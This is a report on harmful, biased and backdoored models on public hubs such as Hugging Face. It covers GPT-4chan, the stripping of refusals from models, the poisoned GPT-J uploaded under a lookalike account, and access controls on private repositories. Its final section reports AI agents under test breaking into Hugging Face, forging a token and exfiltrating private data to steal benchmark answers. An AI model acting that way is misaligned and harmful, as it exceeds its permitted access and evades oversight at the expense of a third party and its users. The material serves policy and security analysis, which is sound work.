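# Harmful and biased models on public model hubs: private uploads, access limits, liability and evidence of misuse

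## What a model hub is and how harmful models get onto one

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to find, download and sometimes run. The largest general one belongs to Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016. Civitai, a smaller rival, specialises in models that generate images. University groups, big AI laboratories, students and hobbyists all publish on these sites. Most of what they publish is ordinary, such as speech recognisers, translators, image classifiers and chat models. But everyone uses the same upload form, and some people use it to share models that write hate speech, make sexual images of real people or help with crimes. Others share well-meant models that treat some groups of people worse than others.

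Hubs grew out of code-sharing sites such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008). In *Moderating model marketplaces*, the main academic study of how hub companies police uploads, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat uploading by outsiders as a hub's defining feature. By that definition, the image generator Midjourney is not a hub, because its customers can make pictures with it but cannot easily add their own models. Hugging Face started out making chatbots and then turned to hosting models. Its researchers later recalled that before the hub existed, people posted trained models "just anywhere", so finding one that worked with your software was largely luck.

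### What people upload

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. The uploader puts them in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of every change and a model card describing the model's uses and limits. A visitor who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine without connecting to the hub. They can also train it further on new data and upload the result, called a fine-tuned variant.

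Many uploads are adapters, add-on files much smaller than a whole model. An adapter changes what a larger model produces and does nothing without that model. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns small tables of numbers that adjust them. One layer of a model might have a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The trainer learns two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and their product is added to W, so the layer uses W + BA. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. A hobbyist can therefore teach an image model one artist's style, or one person's face, and share the result as a small download.

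Quantised copies use fewer bits per weight so that good models can run on ordinary computers. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop, though its answers are slightly worse. The people who make and upload these copies often have no connection with the original developer.

A Space is an app on Hugging Face that runs in the visitor's browser, often with a model working behind it on the host's computers. The visitor types a request and gets back a picture or a paragraph without downloading the model. For someone with no technical skill, this is the easiest way to use a model, harmful or otherwise. Making a model has become easier too. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2023 Hugging Face product that trained a model from an uploaded dataset without the customer writing any code.

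### The hubs, and the sale of the largest

In August 2023 Hugging Face hosted a little over 300,000 model repositories. By its own count in December 2026, it has more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces (apps). Three months earlier, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gave lower figures of 500,000 datasets and 1 million apps, and reported over 18 million users and over 200,000 companies. Hugging Face hosts too many models for any staff to review one by one.

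Civitai caters to amateurs, who use it to share tuned versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion. It also offers advice on prompts, forums and community challenges. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software of all kinds, including models and the code that trains and runs them. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. Its users can download models, usually quantised ones, from its online library with a single command.

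On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times annualised revenue. Roughly $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). As of 4 December the two companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators agree. Huang lost the top job at Nvidia in November and resumed it on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the upheaval had not stopped the plan.

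The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Gorwa and Veale had already called the hub a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Control of the hub also matters for harmful models, because its owner decides which models stay up.

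The terms of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face include little about moderation. According to the summary in Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator commits the company to keeping the platform open, letting people upload and download the models they choose, and supporting other chipmakers. Huang added that nobody will have to use Nvidia hardware. These promises are meant to reassure competitors. Taken literally, "the models they choose" would rule out all moderation, but Nvidia can hardly mean that, since Hugging Face already restricts models under its content rules. Huang's announcement lists safety among the things Nvidia's engineers could improve, but gives no detail.

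### Four kinds of harmful model

It is easy to upload a harmful model to a hub. Gorwa and Veale compare hubs with other technologies that have both good and bad uses, such as drones or nuclear components. They observe that the riskiest of those technologies come from regulated industries, whereas anyone can open an account on a hub and upload a powerful model "with virtually no policy constraints". Hubs choose whether to allow this. Of the eleven sites Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023, several, including Mage.Space, Modelplace.AI and Google's Kaggle Models, accepted models only through a form or by email. The big hubs let people upload directly.

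Some models are harmful because someone trained them to be. The best-known example is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Other examples include adapters made to generate sexual images of a particular woman.

Other models had safeguards that someone later removed. Developers usually train chat models to decline certain requests. That training is stored in the weights, so a person who has the weights can undo it with further training. For example, a user might download a chat model that refuses to write a message impersonating someone's bank, retrain it until it complies, and upload the new version with "uncensored" in its name. The retraining removes only the refusal, because the original model already had the knowledge needed to write the message.

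A model can be biased without anyone intending it. An image model that learned from pictures in which most chief executives are white men will tend to draw a white man when a user asks for a chief executive. Hugging Face researchers have studied this kind of bias in image generators. Because no single picture of a white executive is objectionable, an uploader can easily miss the problem, and so can a reviewer who samples only a handful of outputs.

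Hidden behaviour is the hardest to notice, because the model does what its card promises nearly all the time. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing GPT-J, an open language model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon while answering other questions normally. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The company deliberately chose a silly falsehood, but a malicious uploader could have chosen one that benefited them, or uploaded a coding model that inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

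These kinds can overlap. An uncensored model may also be biased, and a model trained to offend may carry a hidden trigger.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator who gets a complaint about a photograph can look at it, though its context may raise hard questions. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are different because they both contain content and are tools.

Generative models memorise some of their training data, even though their weights are only lists of numbers. Researchers test for this by giving a language model the opening words of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original text. GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. If some of the memorised material is illegal, Gorwa and Veale see no good reason to treat the weights differently from a compressed file of the same material that everybody knows how to unpack.

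The comparison with a compressed file gets weaker when the model produces something that was never in the data, which Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction. An audio model may reproduce a person's voice speaking sentences that the person never spoke, and a language model may assemble a biography from facts scattered over many pages. The host then has no original to search for, and often cannot see the training data anyway. A model might count as the image it could produce when somebody bundles it with a prompt that yields the image, when such prompts circulate, or simply when it is able to produce the image. Gorwa and Veale leave this open, which seems right, because the last answer would include a great many general-purpose image models.

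People with very different aims can use the same model file. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". This is partly right, since a model that writes hate speech can help a researcher build a detector for it. But the argument doesn't settle much, because while a hateful picture upsets the people who see it, someone can build a generative model into software that keeps producing new material.

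So what should a host go by? Gorwa and Veale offer three possibilities, which they liken to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law:

- **Intended use**, which the host reads off the model card, title and description. This is cheap, and it depends on the uploader being candid.
- **Actual misuse**, once the host learns of it. That requires someone to watch what happens away from the site, and by then the harm has begun.
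- **Likely use**, given what the model can do. The host has to predict, and if it is strict about its predictions it will remove a lot of models that people mostly use innocently.

They think intended use is the easiest thing for hubs to manage. Judging a model by its intended use works tolerably if somebody trained it to offend or if its name advertises that it is uncensored, although the host cannot tell from the name whether a downloader is a criminal or a safety researcher. This approach is nearly useless for bias, which nobody intended, and worse than useless for hidden behaviour, because the stated purpose conceals it. Their argument is conceptual, backed by case studies, and gives no figure for how often hosts misjudge a model, but it does explain why rules written for posts and pictures fit models badly.

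### Who can act, and who loses control

Four parties have some control over a model on a hub: the developer of the base model (the original that variants build on), the uploader, the host and the user. One person may fill more than one role, as Kilcher did when he trained and uploaded GPT-4chan. Each party's options depend heavily on whether anyone has downloaded the weights yet.

| Party | Before anyone downloads the weights | Afterwards |
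|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Decides whether to release it, what safety training it gets and under what licence | Can change later versions and pursue breaches of the licence |
| Uploader | Chooses private upload, gated access or open release; writes the warnings | Can delete or restrict the repository, but not the copies |
| Host | Can hide, restrict or remove the repository and switch off its Spaces | Can still do all of this on its own site, and nowhere else |
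| User | Can only send requests, if a Space is running | Can run, alter and republish the model |

Once a user downloads a model, they control that copy, and the developer, uploader and host no longer do. A licence still formally binds the user, but someone has to find a breach before they can enforce it, and a model running on a private computer sends no reports of how it is used.

Anyone who shares a model publicly loses control of it once someone else downloads it. Someone who uploads an uncensored variant has first downloaded the original, so the base model's developer had lost control before the variant existed. The uploader then loses control of the variant to the next person who downloads it, who may post a quantised (compressed) copy on another hub, under another name and without the warnings.

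Spaces are the exception because the host can limit what the app does or turn it off, as long as the weights stay on the host's machines and visitors only send requests. Once the app is off, visitors who never downloaded the weights can't keep running the model.

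## Ethics review before release, and the GPT-4chan case

Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so developers should consider before uploading it whether to release it at all. Medical researchers need an ethics board's approval before they try a treatment on patients, but developers can upload a model without anyone's approval. Kilcher's GPT-4chan, which he uploaded to Hugging Face in June 2022, shows what can happen when people consider the ethics of a release only afterwards.

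### The model and the bots

Kilcher began with GPT-J and trained it further on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Academics had published an archive of these posts so that others could study the site. The archive contains 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), and 134.5 million posts, according to Mellor's *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (2022). Anyone could download GPT-J and the archive for free, and Kilcher's defence later depended on this.

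Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board anonymously, like its other users. According to Mellor, he started with one bot and added nine more. The nine wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher estimated was over a tenth of all posts on the board that day. The bots wrote roughly 30,000 posts in total, over two 24-hour periods according to Mellor, or "a few days" according to The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine that published a long account of the affair.

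Kilcher had routed the bots through the Seychelles, according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile with entirely predictable results* (2022), and users began discussing a "seychelles anon" who turned up everywhere. Some suspected a government agent. Empty posts exposed the bots. The model had learned to leave the text blank from users who posted only a picture, but the bots couldn't attach pictures. After Kilcher switched them off, people on the board kept accusing each other of being bots.

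On 3 June he released a video about the project. He also published the weights, code for running the model on a server, benchmark scores, and a model card that predicted racist and sexist output and strongly advised against careless deployment. He withheld the bots' code but offered logs of their exchanges with users to researchers who wrote to him.

### Hugging Face's four decisions

In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's discussion page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots write 30,000 posts unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that anyone could download the model. Three days after the upload, Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied to them. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said that, after a lot of internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model up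 on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model and the board, and the widget for trying the model in a browser had to be disabled.

Delangue gave several reasons. He said the field benefited from seeing what a model trained on such data could do and how it compared with others, and that the project had exposed weaknesses in an existing benchmark. He also said it might help researchers examine parts of the web that already end up, unnoticed, in the training data of other models.

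That position lasted about a day. On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out a gating feature in response to the row and switched it on for GPT-4chan, so visitors had to request access before downloading. Soon afterwards it blocked all downloads of the model, and later that month it announced that the block would stay (The Algorithmic Bridge, *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*). *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) quotes the company's explanation that it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. Hugging Face left the model's page, documentation and discussion in place.

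Taken literally, that standard is impossible for any gate to meet, because a gate only controls who gets the file. Applied evenly, it would rule out every risky model that Hugging Face gates today. The company was probably judging this one model and gave a general reason. It had little else to cite. Gorwa and Veale found that it had no content policy covering such a case, only terms of service from May 2021 that let it remove anything it had "a concern" about.

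Before the model was blocked, it had been downloaded over 1,400 times according to The Gradient and more than 1,000 times according to Mellor, who also quotes a researcher who put the number at 1,500 on 7 June. The differences seem to come from rounding and timing. At least one user had also copied the files to other sites before the block and said so in the thread.

Delangue also wrote that if Kilcher had asked beforehand, Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage him. His colleague Lewis Tunstall then said publicly that Kilcher had been in touch before releasing the model, that the gate wasn't ready, and that in hindsight the company should have asked him to wait. The two statements are compatible because Delangue was talking about the bots and Tunstall about the upload. If Tunstall is right, Hugging Face, an outside party, had a chance to delay the release and let it go ahead.

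### Bots on a forum, weights on a hub

Most of the debate did not separate the use of the bots from the release of the model. Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with building and testing the model, but objected to letting anyone download it. Yet her evidence of danger came from the bots, and her best-known remark, that the experiment would never pass an ethics board, was also about them. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, goes further and calls both the deception and the release clear violations of the guidelines that such boards apply. Vee has a good case on the deception, but judging the release of a model falls outside the boards' purpose.

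Research ethics boards protect the people whom researchers study. The US federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Kilcher's bots interacted with thousands of strangers, and he kept the logs. A university researcher proposing this as a study would expect the ethics board to ask why the users couldn't consent, whether the deception was necessary, and what reading the posts might do to them. Saying that a board would never approve it may be a little strong, since boards do approve some studies that deceive people when the risk is small. The risk here would be hard to call small, because Oakden-Rayner says many teenagers read the message board.

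Publishing a model's weights involves no interaction with anyone, and the people a later user might harass take no part in the research. The US rules also tell review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks. A board can therefore approve a project, or decide that it needs no approval, without asking where the model will end up.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, for example, Young (2026) removed the refusals from a set of chat models and released most of the modified models. He writes in his ethics statement that the work needed no board review because it involved no human participants or personal data, and he acknowledges that the models could be used for harm. Both points are correct. If Young had hired people to label the models' answers, a board would have had reason to examine how reading harmful text might affect them, but still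 no particular reason to examine the release.

None of this applied to Kilcher, who worked outside any institution, as Vee notes, and told Vice that he was a YouTuber playing a prank. Messages on his public Discord server, which The Gradient summarises, indicate that the project began as a plan for a paper, with the bots as a sort of Turing test. He dropped the paper, and a decision like that can determine whether a project needs ethics review, even though it doesn't change what the forum's users read.

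### The case against releasing the weights

Oakden-Rayner argued that nobody needed to speculate about the risk, because the model had already written tens of thousands of hateful posts. She suggested that researchers should register and describe their project before receiving the weights, as they do for some collections of medical data. The comparison is loose, because registration for medical data mainly protects the patients in the data, whereas GPT-4chan's potential victims aren't in any dataset. Whoever ran the register would therefore have to judge what each applicant intended to do to other people.

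Other critics worried about volume. One participant in KCramer's thread pointed out that a visitor typing into the browser widget gets one reply at a time, whereas someone with the weights can generate and post text automatically. This was a fair criticism of Hugging Face's original decision, because turning off the widget stopped curious visitors but left the download available to people who could run a bot. Arthur Holland Michel, an AI researcher, told Vice that if one person could put out 30,000 comments in a few days, a coordinated team could do far more.

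There is little evidence about how toxic the model was in ordinary use, though nobody, including Kilcher, disputes that it was vile. Kathryn Cramer (KCramer), a graduate student at the University of Vermont, fed it four harmless tweets, got offensive text back from three, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, since three out of four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The bots were also replying to 4chan threads, which are nothing like her tweets.

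Kilcher argued that the release would be of limited help to a would-be abuser, because the bots were the hard part of the engineering and he had withheld them. The Gradient replies that he had outlined how to build such a model, released the finished weights and supplied code for running them. This would give someone who can program but has never trained a language model the piece they were missing. This seems the best argument against release, because it doesn't depend on anyone having misused the model yet.

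### The case for releasing them

Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm that access to GPT-4chan had caused and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words, and he didn't get one. Neither Vice nor The Gradient reports a case of a downloader using the model to harm anyone. But he issued the challenge within days of the upload, and readers can't tell from a hateful post which model wrote it, so a real case would have been hard to trace. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that waiting for proof missed the point. That argument would also apply to GPT-J, because a thoughtful person could have foreseen something like GPT-4chan when EleutherAI released it, yet few of Kilcher's critics wanted GPT-J withdrawn.

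Kilcher's demand for a harm *unique* to this model is the part of his challenge worth taking seriously, because one more copy of something people can already get elsewhere does little damage. But turning GPT-J and the 4chan archive into GPT-4chan took skill, computing time and some patience (the whole project, including the bots, took about three months). Kilcher conceded that the effect of publishing was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant, and no one measured it. His position also weakens the research case for release. A ready-made model saves researchers and harassers the same work, so if that saving is trivial, much of the research benefit is too.

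In his video, Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan measurably "leads to a more truthful model". GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

The Gradient argues that GPT-4chan's higher TruthfulQA score doesn't show that it is more truthful. On the multiple-choice version, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions that the questions test for. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that guessing gets 25% of the answers right and a model that has learned the common myths gets 20%. Further training on almost anything may make the model forget some of the myths and answer more randomly, which could lift its score to 22% without adding to its knowledge. By the same reasoning, training on strings of random characters might have raised the score further. On the version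 where models write their own answers, TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so irrelevant remarks pass, and GPT-4chan may well have produced many of them.

Vee still regards the result as a legitimate contribution, since a benchmark that ranks GPT-4chan above less offensive models has something wrong with it. That seems right, and Kilcher made a version of the point himself, though accounts differ. Mellor and Vee credit him with criticising the benchmark, while The Gradient says that, to its knowledge, he never presented the result that way. Either way, the finding is an argument for publishing the scores. Kilcher told Vice that he posted the weights so that others could reproduce his results, but they could have asked him for a copy, as they had to for the logs.

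The best justification for the release is research on toxic speech, since a model can generate many training examples for hate-speech detectors. The Gradient lists four earlier projects that used models to generate hateful text for this purpose. None released a model trained to produce it, and one of them, ToxiGen, required people to fill in a form to get the data. Researchers had therefore already found ways to do such work without an open download. The Gradient also claims that the 1,400 downloads were "clearly not" by academics intending research, but a download counter doesn't record who people are, so neither The Gradient nor Kilcher could know this.

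### Who else could have reviewed it

Universities can set up a review that covers what ethics boards leave out. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, makes some AI grants conditional on applicants describing the risks to society and how they would reduce them. The review happens before the work starts, so reviewers can't examine a finished model, and it covers only applicants for those grants.

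NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist, which in 2024 included a question about whether they had described safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to separate ethics reviewers. This process gives authors a reason to think about misuse, but they often post the weights online with a preprint, months before any reviewer reads the paper, and the weights stay public even if the conference rejects it. The checklist also doesn't cover people who release a model without submitting a paper, such as a YouTuber.

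Laboratories review their own releases. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published smaller versions in stages and eventually released the full model. The Gradient notes that GPT-2 did not cause harm, which could mean either that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary. Staged release gives a laboratory time to see how people use a weaker model, but it leaves the decision with the organisation that wants to publish.

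Kilcher's peers condemned him after the release. On 21 June 2022 Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement against the *deployment* of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang acknowledged that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the public letter against one independent researcher as smacking of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee raises a more fundamental doubt, noting that the signatories came mostly from universities and large companies but appealed to the norms of an "AI community" that now includes many hobbyists who have never had ties to either.

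The host is the only one of these parties that every uploader has to deal with. Oakden-Rayner wanted hosts to act as "model custodians", responsible for how the models they hold are used.

### What became of Hugging Face's review process

During the dispute, Delangue admitted that Hugging Face had only begun to address ethics review, and he asked the community for advice. The process that followed deals almost entirely with models already online.

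Hugging Face's content policy of August 2022 had clear guidelines for comments and discussions. Gorwa and Veale found that it provided for public discussion of models and datasets but stated no principles for judging them. In September the company added a button for flagging a model. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) explained that the staff who worked on ethics were deliberately not a dedicated team, because everyone in the company should share the responsibility. That reasoning has some merit, but it also meant that no one was specifically responsible for reviewing risky uploads before release.

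In June 2023, a new Hugging Face policy brought models under the same rules as other content. Staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent the central value and promised to intervene in conflicts between users and uploaders "only when necessary". Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from the same year, describes a process that starts after a model is uploaded. Users flag the model, and staff review the case. Staff may then make the model less visible, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access.

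Under Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, a person who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and the report opens a public discussion. This suits a dispute over a mislabelled dataset, but it can expose someone who reports a hateful model to abuse. After Oakden-Rayner criticised GPT-4chan on Twitter, she received a stream of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

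The closest thing to a check before release is Hugging Face's requirement that users, before uploading, take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The requirement appears in the April 2025 version of the company's content policy, which was still in force in October 2026 and is quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A heading on that page suggests that the requirement may bind only users in Australia. Uploaders do the check themselves, no one at Hugging Face has to see the result, and ordinary hate speech isn't covered.

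### A release decision in 2026, and the "already public" argument

So in practice, the researcher usually decides alone. Young's ethics statement is a useful example of such a decision because it sorts the material into groups and gives reasons for most of them. He produced 46 edited models from ten base models.

| Material | What Young did with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 36 models, from eight base models | Released openly | Similar models were already public |
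| 5 models based on OLMo-2-32B | Gated, with automatic approval | Found no public version with the refusals removed |
| 5 models based on Gemma-2-27B | Kept in private repositories | Gemma's terms may forbid sharing them |
| Code, settings, logs and labels for each answer | Released openly | Lets others repeat the audit |
| The models' answers to harmful prompts | Kept private | None stated |

This is much more careful than Kilcher's release. Young also gives two good reasons for having the weights themselves, both better than a score on TruthfulQA. Rebuilding some of the models from their stored settings gave slightly different results on other hardware, so anyone who wants to check his measurements needs the exact files. People who design defences also need fixed models to test them on.

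Young kept his edited Gemma-2 models private because of the licence. He openly released his edited versions of Gemma 4, a newer model in the same family with a more permissive licence. Nothing in the statement suggests that the edited Gemma-2 models were more dangerous. In this case, the decision to release depended on the licence, although one might have expected it to depend on the risk.

For the rest, Young relies on the argument that similar models are already public. Kilcher made the same argument about GPT-2 and GPT-J, but those models still needed fine-tuning to behave like his. Young's version is stronger because other people had already published versions of nine of his ten base models with the refusals removed. Someone looking for an uncensored chat model gains little from having a second one.

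How much releasing Young's models adds depends on whether they work better than the versions already public, and the evidence on this is incomplete. Young tested public versions for five of the nine base models. For the other four, he established that such versions exist but did not measure how often they still refuse. He acknowledges this and claims only that comparable models are available, not that they are equally effective. If his versions comply more often or lose less ability, releasing them does add something, and nobody knows whether this is true for those four. Releasing them could also weaken later removals, because if a host takes down the older versions, a second set may still be available under another account.

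The argument that such a model is already available is also weak because each release that relies on it becomes evidence for the next. The first release can't rely on it, so a strict control would do the most good at that point.

As far as Young could establish, his was the first public release of OLMo-2 with its refusals removed, and he treated it differently for that reason. But the gate he chose automatically approves anyone who has a Hugging Face account and shares contact details, and Young says this does not limit who can get the weights. Approving requests by hand would have served both of his research purposes and required only some correspondence. The next person who removes the refusals from OLMo-2 and considers publishing the result will find that a similar model is already public.

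## Private uploads: what they protect and what they leave open

Young put his edited Gemma-2 models in private repositories, the strictest visibility setting on the hub. A private upload lets a team store and test a risky model while it decides whether to publish. The setting keeps strangers from getting the model, as long as the team chooses it before any of them downloads the files.

### Who can see, download and run a private model

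The owner chooses between public and private when creating a repository and can switch later. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, other people cannot find a private repository through search or copy its files. Anyone else who types its address gets a "Repo not found" error, so they can't tell whether a model is there.

Only the owner can open a private repository on a personal account. An organisation is a shared account for a company, laboratory or class, and all its members can normally see its private repositories. In a big laboratory, that could be hundreds of people.

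Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how administrators on paid plans can limit a private repository to chosen members of their organisation by putting it in a resource group. Each member of the group gets a role, from "read", which lets them see and download the files, up to "admin", which lets them add and remove people. The organisation's administrators can still manage every group. An optional auto-join setting adds all the organisation's current and future members to the group, which would remove the restriction.

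A team can run a model by renting an endpoint, a hosted copy that answers requests over a network. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* lists three levels of security. A public endpoint needs no login, a protected one needs a Hugging Face token (a password for software), and a private one works only over a private link to the customer's cloud account. A careless team could therefore keep the weights private but still let anyone who found a public endpoint's address use the model. The team could switch the endpoint off, as it could with a Space.

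### Why going private does not undo publication

In its *Terms of Service* (2022), Hugging Face promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep the contents of a private repository confidential. An uploader who makes the repository public grants every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use, copy, distribute and adapt its contents. Nothing in the terms cancels that licence if the uploader later makes the repository private again.

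Suppose a student publishes a model on Monday, 40 people download it, and the student makes it private on Tuesday. Nobody else can now download it from that page, but the 40 people keep their files and their licence. Because the licence is granted to every user, people who missed the download arguably have it too, and can use the model under it if one of the 40 passes on a copy.

The licence covers use "through our Services and functionalities", which could mean only use on the hub. If the uploader attached their own customary licence, the terms leave that licence in force. Someone who already has a copy would still have it, but these points could matter in a dispute over what they may do with it.

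The terms dated 15 September 2022 are still in force in 2026. ConductAtlas last captured them on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no change since it began tracking them. ConductAtlas' *Private Repository Confidentiality* gives 5 May 2026 as the date of the last update, but the clause it quotes matches the 2022 wording.

When a user closes an account, Hugging Face promises to make commercially reasonable efforts to delete the user's own repositories within 90 days. It does not delete the user's contributions to other people's repositories, or copies that Hugging Face or other users made.

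### An example: a model that writes slurs

Suppose four researchers are building a filter for a forum and want to know which slurs it misses. They fine-tune an open chat model on abusive posts until it produces thousands of new insults and misspellings, then run its output through the filter.

The four begin by uploading the weights to a private repository, and the first risk is choosing the wrong organisation. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case study from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation under a real company's name. Employees mistook it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models, all of which the researcher, as owner, could read and change. The four should ask a colleague for the right organisation instead of searching for it.

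During internal testing, the main risk is that too many people have access. If a laboratory's organisation on the hub has 60 members and no resource groups, all 60 can download a slur generator that only four of them need. Each download also puts a copy on a laptop or server, where the hub's access settings don't apply.

Testers can also leak their tokens, and anyone who finds a token can open whatever it gives access to. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. These included keys to cloud storage and databases, so the figure indicates how often people expose credentials, but not how many private models could be accessed with them.

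The team then wants outside reviewers, perhaps a linguist and a forum moderator. They would have to join the organisation, and on a paid plan the team could put them in a resource group with the "read" role. A reviewer could keep the weights or pass them on. Removing reviewers from the group later does not delete their downloads, so the team needs its own agreement with them about confidentiality and deletion. Letting them send requests to a protected endpoint would be safer. They couldn't study the weights that way, but someone judging a slur filter rarely needs to.

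When the tests are over, the team has to decide what to do with the model:

- **Publishing** lets other filter builders use it, and harassers too. The repository's revision history becomes public too, which could expose early versions and test data that the team thought it had deleted. Copying the final files to a new repository avoids this.
- **Gating** narrows the audience, but anyone who gets the file can pass it on.
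- **Deletion** removes the hub's copy. The team can no longer rerun its tests, other researchers can't check them, and any copies that testers or reviewers made survive.

Publishing the model looks like the worst choice here. Other filter builders mostly need examples of abuse, and the team can give them a checked set without sharing a model that can generate more. The team could keep the model private until the filter is finished, then offer gated access if other laboratories have a good reason to want it, or delete it if they don't.

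### What the host can open and auditors cannot

Hugging Face can look inside private repositories. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Privacy Policy* quotes a policy in which the company reserves the right to access users' information without consent for "legitimate interests such as maintaining security on its Services" or to meet legal obligations. ConductAtlas' *Company Access to Private Content* applies this right to content marked private and mentions only security and legal duties. But "such as" makes security one example of a legitimate interest, so the company could argue for others.

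Some access by the host is desirable when a model is harmful. Hugging Face's terms forbid unlawful content in both private and public repositories, and the company can remove either. But most of its reviews begin with a report, and other users can't report a model they can't see. A moderator is therefore unlikely to contact someone who keeps an adapter trained to reproduce a neighbour's face in a private repository.

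Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect the confidentiality of private uploads. Hugging Face may share "User Information" and personal information with companies that join its corporate group through an acquisition, but it is unclear whether that includes the weights in a private repository. A chip company that competes with Nvidia and stores unreleased models on the hub would want to know before the deal closes. Hugging Face can also transfer its terms to a successor without users' consent and change them on ten days' notice.

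Outside auditors can't access a private model unless its owner lets them. An academic who suspects that a laboratory's private model is biased can't find it, download it or confirm that it exists. If the laboratory publishes test scores but keeps the weights private, others have to rebuild the model to check the scores, and as Young found, a rebuilt model can differ slightly from the original.

### Whether the July 2026 intrusion reached private repositories

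In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had set them a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

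Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another such test.

It is unclear from the summary whether those datasets were private, but OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents read rows from private datasets and downloaded private archives. One agent took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Another downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset on the hub. A third copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code.

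The intrusion reached private repositories, and some of their contents ended up on public pages. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had opened a customer's private model. That finding is good evidence but may be incomplete, because it is based on the roughly 17,600 actions its investigators could recover.

The agents could probably have taken private models as well. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and they took the 731-megabyte file with a token forged from the company's own signing material. The fact that they didn't take the models is little reassurance, because they wanted test answers and had no use for a slur generator.

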